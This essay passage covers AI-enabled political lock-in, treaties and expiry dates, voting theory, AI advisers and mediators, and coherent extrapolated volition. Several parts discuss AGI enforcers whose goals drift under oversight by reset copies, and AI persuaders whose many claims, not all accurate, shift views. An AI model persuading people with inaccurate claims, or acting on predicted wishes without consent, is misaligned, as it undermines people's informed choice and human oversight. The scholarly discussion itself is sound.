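Today, judges can reinterpret a constitution and officers can ignore it. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could avoid both problems by training an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and by making all military and police machines obey that AGI. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places. When a later version had to rule on something new, the government could start up an original copy and ask whether it agreed, as if Americans could consult James Madison instead of the Supreme Court. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's machines would enforce the treaty.

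Preserving the rule exactly is the easy part. Suppose random faults corrupt 1% of copies between inspections, and each inspection resets every copy to the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong in at most 3 of every 10,000 inspections, and with five, in about 1 of every 100,000. Keeping the copies far apart protects them against fires and earthquakes.

But error correction can't stop an AGI from changing its mind. A system that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns may alter how it understands a word like "democracy". Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about this part of their argument and about whether an AGI can be given the intended goal in the first place. They suggest resetting systems often, having less experienced copies supervise them, and showing the evidence in hard cases to several copies in different orders. A government that still feared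 such drift could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress. That would make it very stable, but it would give up much of what might make its future good.

Such a government would also have to prevent revolt, and in the extreme case it could assign one AGI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or about $88,000 a year per person. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the yearly cost per person would be about $2,400 after 20 years.

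### Rulers who do not die and successors who agree

MacAskill suggests that if Stalin could have copied his mind into computers, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A longer life alone would help a dictator less, because he would still face coups if he relied on human soldiers. Living longer would help most once machines already protected him. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. However, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

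Anyone's views would also probably change over a thousand years. MacAskill responds that people may learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences, which could let them keep their views fixed. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead many others to do something similar.

Rulers could also choose who comes after them. Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose makers decide what the AIs want. A dictator could fill a country with beings who sincerely admired him, and would then have no need for secret police. Even without a dictator, makers who gave every new mind the morality of their own time could end the moral progress that comes from new generations. The weakest assumption here is that the makers agree. Thousands of companies and millions of parents would pass on different values. Designing minds would therefore fix a whole society's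 outlook only if a few people controlled the design or the pressure to conform were very strong.

### First claims in space

Conquest has undone many political settlements, but it would stop if defence became much easier than attack everywhere. MacAskill thinks star systems might be easy to defend. If so, whoever reached them first could keep them indefinitely, and all later trade would start from that first distribution. The race to claim them could begin soon after superintelligence. The Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Wiblin noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that those who left later couldn't overtake the first.

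The assumption about defence is the easiest to question. As MacAskill acknowledges, castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody found a way to defeat them. His argument requires defenders to keep their advantage until nothing important is left to invent, and nobody knows whether a star system could hold off a neighbour that had spent a million years preparing an attack.

A race within the solar system could start much sooner. According to the summary of a podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States might then try to keep rivals out of space, though Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects it to build the capability to do so but not use it. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. The first country to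 build industry in space would get scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure, and materials that it didn't have to lift from Earth.

### From possible to likely

Sceptics point out that civilisation has always been in flux. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. This shows that flux can end, but the ball settles because friction slows it, and the dispute is about whether anything will do the same to society. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it hand-wavy.

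Rulers could achieve permanence in stages. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, then for 40, and so on. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of failure. Ten steps cover 10,230 years, and the government has a 35% chance of completing them all. If the chance of failure starts at 10% but halves at each step, the government has an 81% chance of never falling. A government with a constant 1% annual risk of falling would have practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

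Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible. MacAskill also thinks people may well bring it about. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement. Plenty of past rulers tried to entrench themselves, so some future ones probably will too, but it is harder to say whether they would win against opponents with similar technology.

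### Laws that lapse by themselves

If decisions might soon last indefinitely, one precaution is to give them an end date. Forethought traces the idea to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive on a given day would be dead in a little under 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire by then, because the majority that had passed it would no longer exist. He argued that a law with a time limit is easier to escape than one that people must repeal, because factions capture legislatures and procedural hurdles block repeal.

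Madison objected in 1790 that letting a constitution expire on a set date could leave a country without a government. He expected property to lose value as the date approached, and he thought the government would never gain the respect that comes with age. He also thought that a generation that builds something for its descendants may fairly leave them part of the debt.

Constitutions have been less durable than Jefferson feared. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions since 1789 and estimated their life expectancy at about 19 years, the same term Jefferson proposed. Constitutions lasted longer if many groups took part in making them, if they were fairly easy to amend, and if they were detailed. Detail may help because groups that have bargained over many provisions have more to lose by starting again. India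 has the longest constitution of any country, and its parliament has amended it more than a hundred times since 1950.

These are correlations, and a country calm enough to draft a constitution inclusively might have kept any constitution. The American constitution is also an exception, because it has lasted despite being short and hard to amend. If half of all constitutions failed every 19 years, fewer than one in 5,000 would last as long. But the finding about amendment suggests that people who want a political process to last should let later generations change its contents.

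A time limit can also make an agreement easier to reach. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. After five years its members started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. It also suggests that a law could expire after AIs have done a set amount of computation, rather than after a set number of years, because far more could happen in the next 20 years than in the last 20.

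### Two treaties that postponed the question of ownership

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left the ownership of a vast territory undecided. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. No country gave up its claim under the treaty, but nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim or create a new one. Argentina tested the spirit of this rule in late 1977 by flying a pregnant woman to its base to give birth, but nobody has formally made a new claim. Members can also inspect one another's bases. The treaty survived the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. In 1991 the members also banned mining. From 2048 any member with a vote can call a conference to review the ban, which continues unless they agree to change it.

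The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. In 1976 a group of countries on the equator claimed the orbit above them where satellites stay over one spot, but other countries ignored the claim. The treaty has held less well on whether a company may own what it mines, which the text doesn't clearly settle. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own such material, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. A 1979 agreement would have put the Moon's resources under international management, but no major space power joined it.

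Neither treaty has faced a severe test, because nobody could yet have made much money by mining in Antarctica or on the Moon. Any country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice. That treaty might hold for decades and then fail as soon as breaking it becomes very profitable.

### Binding people in order to keep choices open

MacAskill uses "lock-out" for a decision that binds people in order to keep later choices open. His main example is the US Constitution, which protects elections and free speech so that Americans can go on changing nearly everything else. But an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so the 13 smallest, with less than 5% of the population, could block one. The Constitution also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Because this restriction had an expiry date, Congress was able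 to ban the imports, and it did so from the first day it could. But slavery itself ended only after a civil war, because the people who profited from it could block every peaceful way to abolish it.

He also proposes that nobody settle outside the solar system before 2100. Earlier temporary bans have had mixed results. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments, and within a year they had agreed on safety rules to replace it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The settlement ban would have to last 74 years, and a single launch could defeat it. If the chance of a breach were 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one over the whole period would be 31%.

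The fixed date is also a problem because, if the ban simply ended in 2100, every power would prepare to launch that day, and the strongest would get the most. A safer ban would continue until countries agreed on how to divide what lies beyond. But that would give a veto to anyone who never wants the ban to end, which was Hanson's complaint about the long reflection. Emergency powers need the opposite default and should end unless a legislature renews them.

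In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out that if lock-in is easy, a society can more easily commit to an open process, but someone can also more easily fix an outcome. MacAskill agreed that this is a tension in the approach. An AI that could guard free elections for a thousand years could keep a ruling party in power just as well. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Their proposal describes the goal well, but it doesn't stop someone else from using the same technology for a worse purpose.

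A society may be more likely to keep its decisions open to revision if a broad coalition protects an open process early, while it has the power to stop anyone from fixing an outcome later. Such a coalition should also be easier to assemble than one that backs a particular creed, because groups that don't know who will win have reason to prefer rules that give the losers another chance. It would still have to protect only a few rules. MacAskill warns that even a commitment to minimal moral norms could grow into a much more thorough lock-in.

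### Expiry dates and rulers who want to stay

In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power, for four years, to make laws without it. By 1937 the parliament contained only his supporters, and it renewed the law that year and again in 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it himself. He observed the expiry date as a formality, but he had removed everyone who could have let the law expire.

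Later rulers have often done something similar by legal means. A 2020 study by the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues examined how presidents evade term limits, which set an end date for a person's power. It found that since 2000, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term had tried to stay. None simply ignored the constitution; most tried to amend it, and others looked for friendly judges or a loyal successor.

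An expiry date is more effective if whoever holds power loses something important when it arrives. Since 1689 the British army has depended on laws that lapse unless Parliament renews them, and the US Constitution doesn't let Congress fund an army for more than two years at a time. A government that ignored such a deadline would need soldiers to serve without legal authority or pay.

A simple model shows why the length of the term matters. Suppose staying in office is worth 10 to a ruler, leaving peacefully is worth 4, and trying to stay and failing costs 6. If *p* is the probability that others defeat the attempt, the ruler tries to stay when

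*10(1 − p) − 6p > 4*

which is true if *p* is below 37.5%. Now suppose *p* starts at 80% and halves every five years as the ruler replaces judges and generals. After five years it is 40%, and the ruler leaves. After ten it is 20%, and he stays. A five-year term therefore holds in this example and a ten-year term fails. A pension and protection from revenge that raised the value of leaving from 4 to 6 would extend the longest safe term from about five and a half years to just over eight.

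If one group had a monopoly on force, *p* would be close to zero from the start, and no expiry date would hold. Wiblin made the same point about open decision-making in general, which would last only as long as the monopoly's holder liked it. Preventing the monopoly is therefore much more useful than asking the group to promise an expiry date.

MacAskill thinks that if governments build superintelligence, a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country, because a majority of its members is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country is. If each of five members has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least three do is about 6%. The real figure would be higher if the same technology or crisis threatened all of them together, as it could. But each member would want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup in any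 of the others.

The coalition could build the expiry date into its military AIs, so that they stopped obeying an office once its mandate ran out. But a ruler who could retrain the AIs could also remove the expiry date, so the members would have to divide control over training for as long as they wanted the rule to last.

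## Voting and public deliberation as ways to decide

Even when rules keep decisions open to revision, people must choose how to make them. The most common method is a vote. A vote can pool what people know about a question whose correct answer nobody knows for certain, such as whether a reactor will leak. It can also settle who gets their way when people want different things, such as a park and a clinic on the same plot of land. Most political decisions involve some of each, and a method can handle one well and the other badly.

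### When a majority knows more than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what people now call the jury theorem. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each of *n* voters has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

*P = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2*

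where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. The result depends heavily on which side of 50% the voters are:

| Number of voters | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 51% | Each right 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 53% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,001 | Practically 0 | 98% | Practically 100% |

With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, because many of the individual errors cancel out. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

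The theorem applies only where a correct answer exists before anybody votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that it is often unclear whether a political question has one. Voters in a presidential election, for instance, may be judging who would best serve the public good, or they may be expressing what they want for themselves.

### One adviser for everyone

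The same false report can mislead every voter, even when secret ballots stop them from copying one another. Voters share evidence, a language and habits of thought. If the available evidence points the wrong way in one case out of five, and each voter usually follows it, even an enormous electorate will be wrong in about one case out of five. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that shared influences put a lower limit on a majority's error rate if and only if they sometimes push voters' accuracy below 50%. If they only reduce it from, say, 60% to 52%, the majority in a large enough electorate will still be right.

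An AI adviser that everyone consults is a dangerous shared influence because it can make the majority less reliable even when it is much more accurate than any single voter. Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time, and each of the 101 voters has a 20% chance of copying it and otherwise decides alone, with the usual 55% accuracy. When the adviser is right, each voter has a 64% chance of being right, and the majority almost always is. When the adviser is wrong, each voter's chance falls to 44%, and the majority is right only 11% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 73% of the time, down from 84% without the adviser. In an electorate of millions, the majority would almost never be wrong without the adviser, but if even one voter in ten copied it, the majority would be right only when the adviser was, or 70% of the time.

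A good enough adviser would still be an improvement. If it were right 95% of the time, the 101 voters would be too. But the quality of their decisions would then depend on whoever trained the adviser.

Asking several AIs the same question helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models came from seven different families, yet together they carried about as much information as two independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared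 errors may be matters of interpretation. Newer models may also differ more from one another, though there is no particular reason to expect this when developers train on much the same text.

People may also misread what a panel of advisers tells them. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Someone who takes dissent as a sign of failure would distrust this panel and prefer a unanimous one, even if its members all shared a blind spot.

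### Rule by the better informed

Some philosophers want to give knowledgeable people more power, for the reason shown in the 45% column of the table. Jason Brennan, the best-known of them, defended the idea in *Against Democracy* (2016). One estimate puts an American's average chance of deciding a presidential election at about one in 60 million, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying the issues. Brennan compares an uninformed electorate to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. Nobody should have to accept that jury's verdict, and he thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under incompetent political decisions. He calls the alternative epistocracy, or rule by those who know. It could mean a test for voters, extra votes for the educated (as John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861), or a council of experts with a veto.

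The jury theorem offers some support for letting a few experts decide. If five independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, more often than the majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. But a majority of 1,001 such voters is right more often than the experts, so a large electorate can make up for a big difference in individual knowledge. Experts who trained at the same few universities are also unlikely to make independent errors.

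In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He argues that people who must obey somebody else's decisions are owed a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that people reasonably disagree about who is wise. Any group selected by a test might also share an unnoticed bias, for example because its members are richer than average.

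Brennan would address the worry about bias by having everyone vote, take a quiz on basic political facts and report their income, sex, race and so on. Statisticians would then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. This keeps the poor and the rich in their actual proportions, but whoever writes the quiz and chooses the statistical model could abuse that discretion, as officials did with literacy tests.

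Estlund's reply seems to me to allow experts to decide narrow questions, such as whether a reactor is safe, provided that voters can dismiss them. It is much stronger on questions about what a society should aim for, where no record of past success shows who the experts are. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) applies the dispute to the choice of values for AI systems. It accepts that a large electorate might in principle choose those values more reliably than a few specialists, but says that anyone who argues this must show that the theorem's assumptions hold here. Those assumptions would clearly fail if most voters had asked the same AI what values AIs should have.

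### Majorities that go round in circles

More knowledge doesn't settle a dispute between people who want different things, and majority voting may not settle it either. Suppose three people have money for one project:

| | Anna | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Park | School | Clinic |
| Second choice | School | Clinic | Park |
| Third choice | Clinic | Park | School |

When a group votes on options two at a time, the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe are choosing between a park, a school and a clinic. Anna and Chloe prefer the park to the school, Anna and Ben prefer the school to the clinic, and Ben and Chloe prefer the clinic to the park, so every project loses to another by two votes to one. If they first choose between the park and the school and then compare the winner with the clinic, the clinic wins. A chair who wanted the park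 would start with the school against the clinic, because the school would win that vote and then lose to the park.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. When there are at least three options, only a dictatorship can turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society while meeting two further conditions. A dictatorship here is a rule under which society always adopts the preferences of one particular person. The first condition is that if everybody prefers one option to another, society must too. The second is that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinions about a third.

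One proof relies on the cycle above. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. Everybody together is decisive, by the first condition. We can divide any decisive group of two or more people into two parts, and give the first part Anna's ranking, the second part Ben's and everyone outside the group Chloe's. Both parts prefer the school to the clinic, so society must too. If society also prefers the school to the park, the second part has got its way alone, since nobody else has that preference. If it doesn't, consistency requires it to prefer the park to the clinic, and then the first part has got its way alone. A further step shows that a group which can get its way alone on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Each decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the division eventually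 leaves a single decisive person.

A society can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the assumptions. Cycles don't occur if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option. But cycles are unavoidable when people vote on how to divide something. If three people share out a sum of money by majority vote, two of them can always gain by agreeing on a new division at the third's expense. This is a reason not to let a simple majority decide how to divide something as valuable as other star systems.

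Some voting methods are also better than others, despite Arrow's theorem. Most elections use plurality rule, under which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. A candidate supported by 40% of voters can win even if the other 60% dislike her, because they may split their votes between two rivals. Forethought thinks that plurality rule represents the will of the people very poorly. It prefers approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, or the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs and breaks cycles by giving priority to the larger majorities. Hardly any major institution applies the decades of research on such methods. Changing the method would shift the balance of power, so the people who benefit from the old one have reason to block the change. A new institution's first voting method may therefore last for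 a very long time.

### What majority rule ignores

Even with only two options, a majority vote doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 51 people would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from a new airport and 49 people living near it would each lose 10. The airport wins, and total wellbeing falls by 439 units.

A minority that loses one vote can hope to win the next, unless the same people lose on every important question. Northern Ireland had regular elections from 1921 to 1972, and the Unionist party, which most Protestants supported, won all of them. The Catholic third of the population could vote throughout this period but had almost no influence on the government.

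Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, lets people express how strongly they feel. A voter may cast several votes on one question, but *v* votes cost *v²*. One person who cares enough to cast three votes against a proposal outvotes two people who each cast one in favour, but pays 9 while they pay 1 each.

The square is there for a reason. Suppose a voter would gain *u* if her side won, each vote raises the chance of that by *q*, and a unit of money is worth *m* to her. She gains most, after paying, when

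*v = qu / 2m*

Someone who cares twice as much therefore casts twice as many votes. In the airport example, each neighbour would cast ten votes and each person on the other side would cast one, so the neighbours would win by 490 to 51. If every vote cost the same, the people who cared most would buy nearly all of them.

Under the same formula, unequal wealth distorts the result. If money is worth a tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, the rich voter will cast ten times as many votes when they care equally. A society can avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of voting credits that nobody can sell. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used such credits in 2019 to rank bills that competed for funding. Credits also help permanent minorities. If 60 people face 40 others on ten questions, each person has 100 credits, and the majority spreads its credits evenly, it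 casts about 190 votes on each question. The minority can put 25 credits per person into each of four questions, cast 200 votes on each, and win all four. But credits measure only which questions matter most to a person, because somebody who hardly cares about politics gets as many as somebody whose home is at stake.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Under quadratic voting, one person who wants nine votes must pay 81, but nine people who cast one vote each pay only 9 altogether. The first person could recruit eight friends, refund their costs and save 72. Fake identities would work even better, as would copies of an AI if each copy could vote. Quadratic voting also gives more influence to people who feel strongly, whatever the source of the feeling, and slave owners felt very strongly about slavery.

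### The moral parliament

Conflicts between moral views are among the hardest to settle by vote, because each view may regard the others' choices as wrong. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a method for a single person who can't decide between several such views. The person imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

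Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a simple prohibition on pork. If she follows the view she finds most probable, she orders the pork pie, which she would enjoy most but thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which she thinks is 50% likely to be permissible. None of the delegates in her parliament objects strongly to the lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord expect them to agree on it.

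One proposal for encouraging compromise is proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes gets a 40% chance of winning. This gives even a 51% majority a reason to find an option that others will also vote for. A small party also can't gain more delegates by claiming that every question is a matter of life and death, whereas such claims can give it more influence when people decide by adding up how much is at stake on each view.

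Citizens could use the same method among themselves, giving each moral outlook seats in proportion to its number of supporters. But Kira's credence in a view is how likely she thinks it is to be true, whereas the number of supporters measures only its popularity. An early opponent of slavery would have had hardly any delegates. Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates also believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would soon find out, so the lottery would have to be genuine. An outlook with 5% support would then win about one decision in 20, which might be tolerable for research grants but not for irreversible decisions.

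People don't need a lottery when they can divide what is at stake. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting a donation between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A society could split land or public money similarly, but it couldn't split a choice such as whether to build superintelligence. Cycles are also a problem for the parliament. If three equally large parties have the rankings of Anna, Ben and Chloe, the result can depend on which two options they compare. Combining many questions into one large negotiation reduces this problem, but soon makes the decision too complicated for anyone to work out.

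### Whether talking first helps

All these methods take people's opinions as they are, but discussion before the vote can change those opinions, for better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the trade-off using the jury theorem. When people talk, they share evidence, so each person has more to base a judgement on, but their judgements also become more alike and their errors less independent.

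The benefit seems larger on factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which one minute of discussion in small groups made the combined answers more accurate than those of people who judged alone. The questions had known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, so the result may not carry over to disagreements about values.

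The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it had time to learn about an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In a series of polls that Texas electricity companies commissioned in the 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In a 2019 poll, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five divisive issues. Compared with a control group, they moved closer together on policy and came to dislike the other party less. About a year later, their votes still differed from the control group's.

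Much of this success probably comes from the format of the deliberative polls, which mixed people with different views, gave them balanced information and had moderators to keep anyone from dominating. In 2005 other researchers had people from liberal Boulder and, separately, from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and members of each group came to agree more with one another. Discussion among people who already agree can therefore make a society more divided.

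In Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The close match suggests that an assembly of 99 people can anticipate what a country will accept. In France, where the government kept the last word, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them. The assembly's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

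### Letting an AI mediate

Few people can spend a weekend on each public question, so it is hard to include everybody, give them an equal say and have them think carefully all at once. Fishkin calls this a trilemma. A mass vote achieves the first two, and a deliberative poll the last two. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to ease the trade-off with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

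Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of statements, for example 32, that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses a voting rule such as the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. The members rank the top drafts and criticise the winner, and the system then writes revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

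The study took place in 2023 with 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a clear but modest advantage. Participants were also less divided afterwards. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight.

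However, the participants wrote to a machine instead of talking to one another, so they may have missed what people learn from having to answer someone face to face. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from a critic, Volpe, that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. A statement that everyone can accept may also hide the disagreement that most needs attention. And whoever controls the model that predicts people's rankings can influence which drafts those people see.

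*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical about AI. If the sceptics stayed away, the participants would no longer represent the public.

The system speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants'. If a country put 100 questions a year to every adult, each adult would still need 25 hours to answer them. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people would no longer learn from the discussion. If most representatives ran on a few similar models, their errors would be correlated, as Kohli found with AI judges, and a debate between 50 million of them might contain much less variety of thought than one between 50 people.

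### AI that out-argues people

Condorcet's argument for voting requires voters to be right more often than not, and defenders of deliberation expect better arguments to win more often than worse ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that expectation when an AI is doing the arguing. In four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. Three of the experiments were about British policy, and participants in those rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

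The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI's effect was another 4.6 points larger. Even after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, they remained about four points behind. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

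The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and counting only the accurate claims made the prediction worse. People's suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

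When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers in a paid study who gave the AI a median of 14 minutes of attention, which few voters would give to a campaign message. But a change of mind only has to last until polling day to affect a decision, and if the decision can't be undone, it won't matter that people later change their minds back.

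The findings suggest two safeguards. An assembly could limit AIs to contributing at human length and speed, which removed their advantage in the experiment. A legislature could require two votes several months apart before any irreversible decision, so that the effect of a short persuasion campaign had time to wear off. Neither safeguard would do much to limit the influence of an AI that people consult every day. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everybody had equal access to such systems, their developers could gain power by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

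### Asking what people would want

An AI might try to work out what voters would choose if they were better informed, had more time and were harder to mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where people's predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky also wanted it to need less agreement to rule something out than to bring something about.

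Yudkowsky's proposal takes the idea behind Brennan's quiz much further. Brennan's statisticians would correct only for missing facts, while Yudkowsky's AI would also correct for faulty reasoning and for people's failure to live up to their own ideals. The AI would look for the values that people would grow into, so it would avoid locking in the opinions of one generation or of its programmers. The proposal assumes that people's wishes would converge on reflection, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt. If those wishes didn't converge, the AI would have little to act on.

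It is also doubtful that anyone can extrapolate a person's wishes neutrally. The AI would have to choose which arguments the imagined person hears, in what order, and which of her conflicting ideals to count as her real one, and different choices could produce a different person. A simulated citizen who hears thousands of powerful arguments might end up with opinions that reflect the arguments more than her, much as people in the persuasion experiments responded to the number of claims. The designers would also have to rely on their own values to decide whose wishes to include.

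Even a perfect prediction of what people would want is not their consent. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation if she understood it still has to ask her. Estlund's reply to the expert applies here too, because knowing what people would want doesn't give an AI the right to impose it. Defenders can answer that doctors act on predicted wishes when a patient is unconscious, and that people who value their independence would, on reflection, want the AI to leave many decisions to them. But voters can be asked, and they couldn't check before the AI took control whether it had correctly predicted their wish to keep those decisions.

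Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome an AI predicts and veto it. This might prevent a disaster, but one person can't consent for billions. The idea is easier to defend if the AI only gives advice: it could publish its prediction and reasons, and an assembly or a referendum could then accept or reject them. Voters might still turn down something they would later have been glad of. They would also need to hear the case against the prediction from someone other than the AI.

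## Markets, bargaining and trade as ways to decide

In a voluntary trade, each side can refuse anything worse than what it already has, whereas the losers of a vote have to live with what the winners chose. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) asks what people with conflicting moral views could gain from trading. In one of his examples, Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they care about much more.

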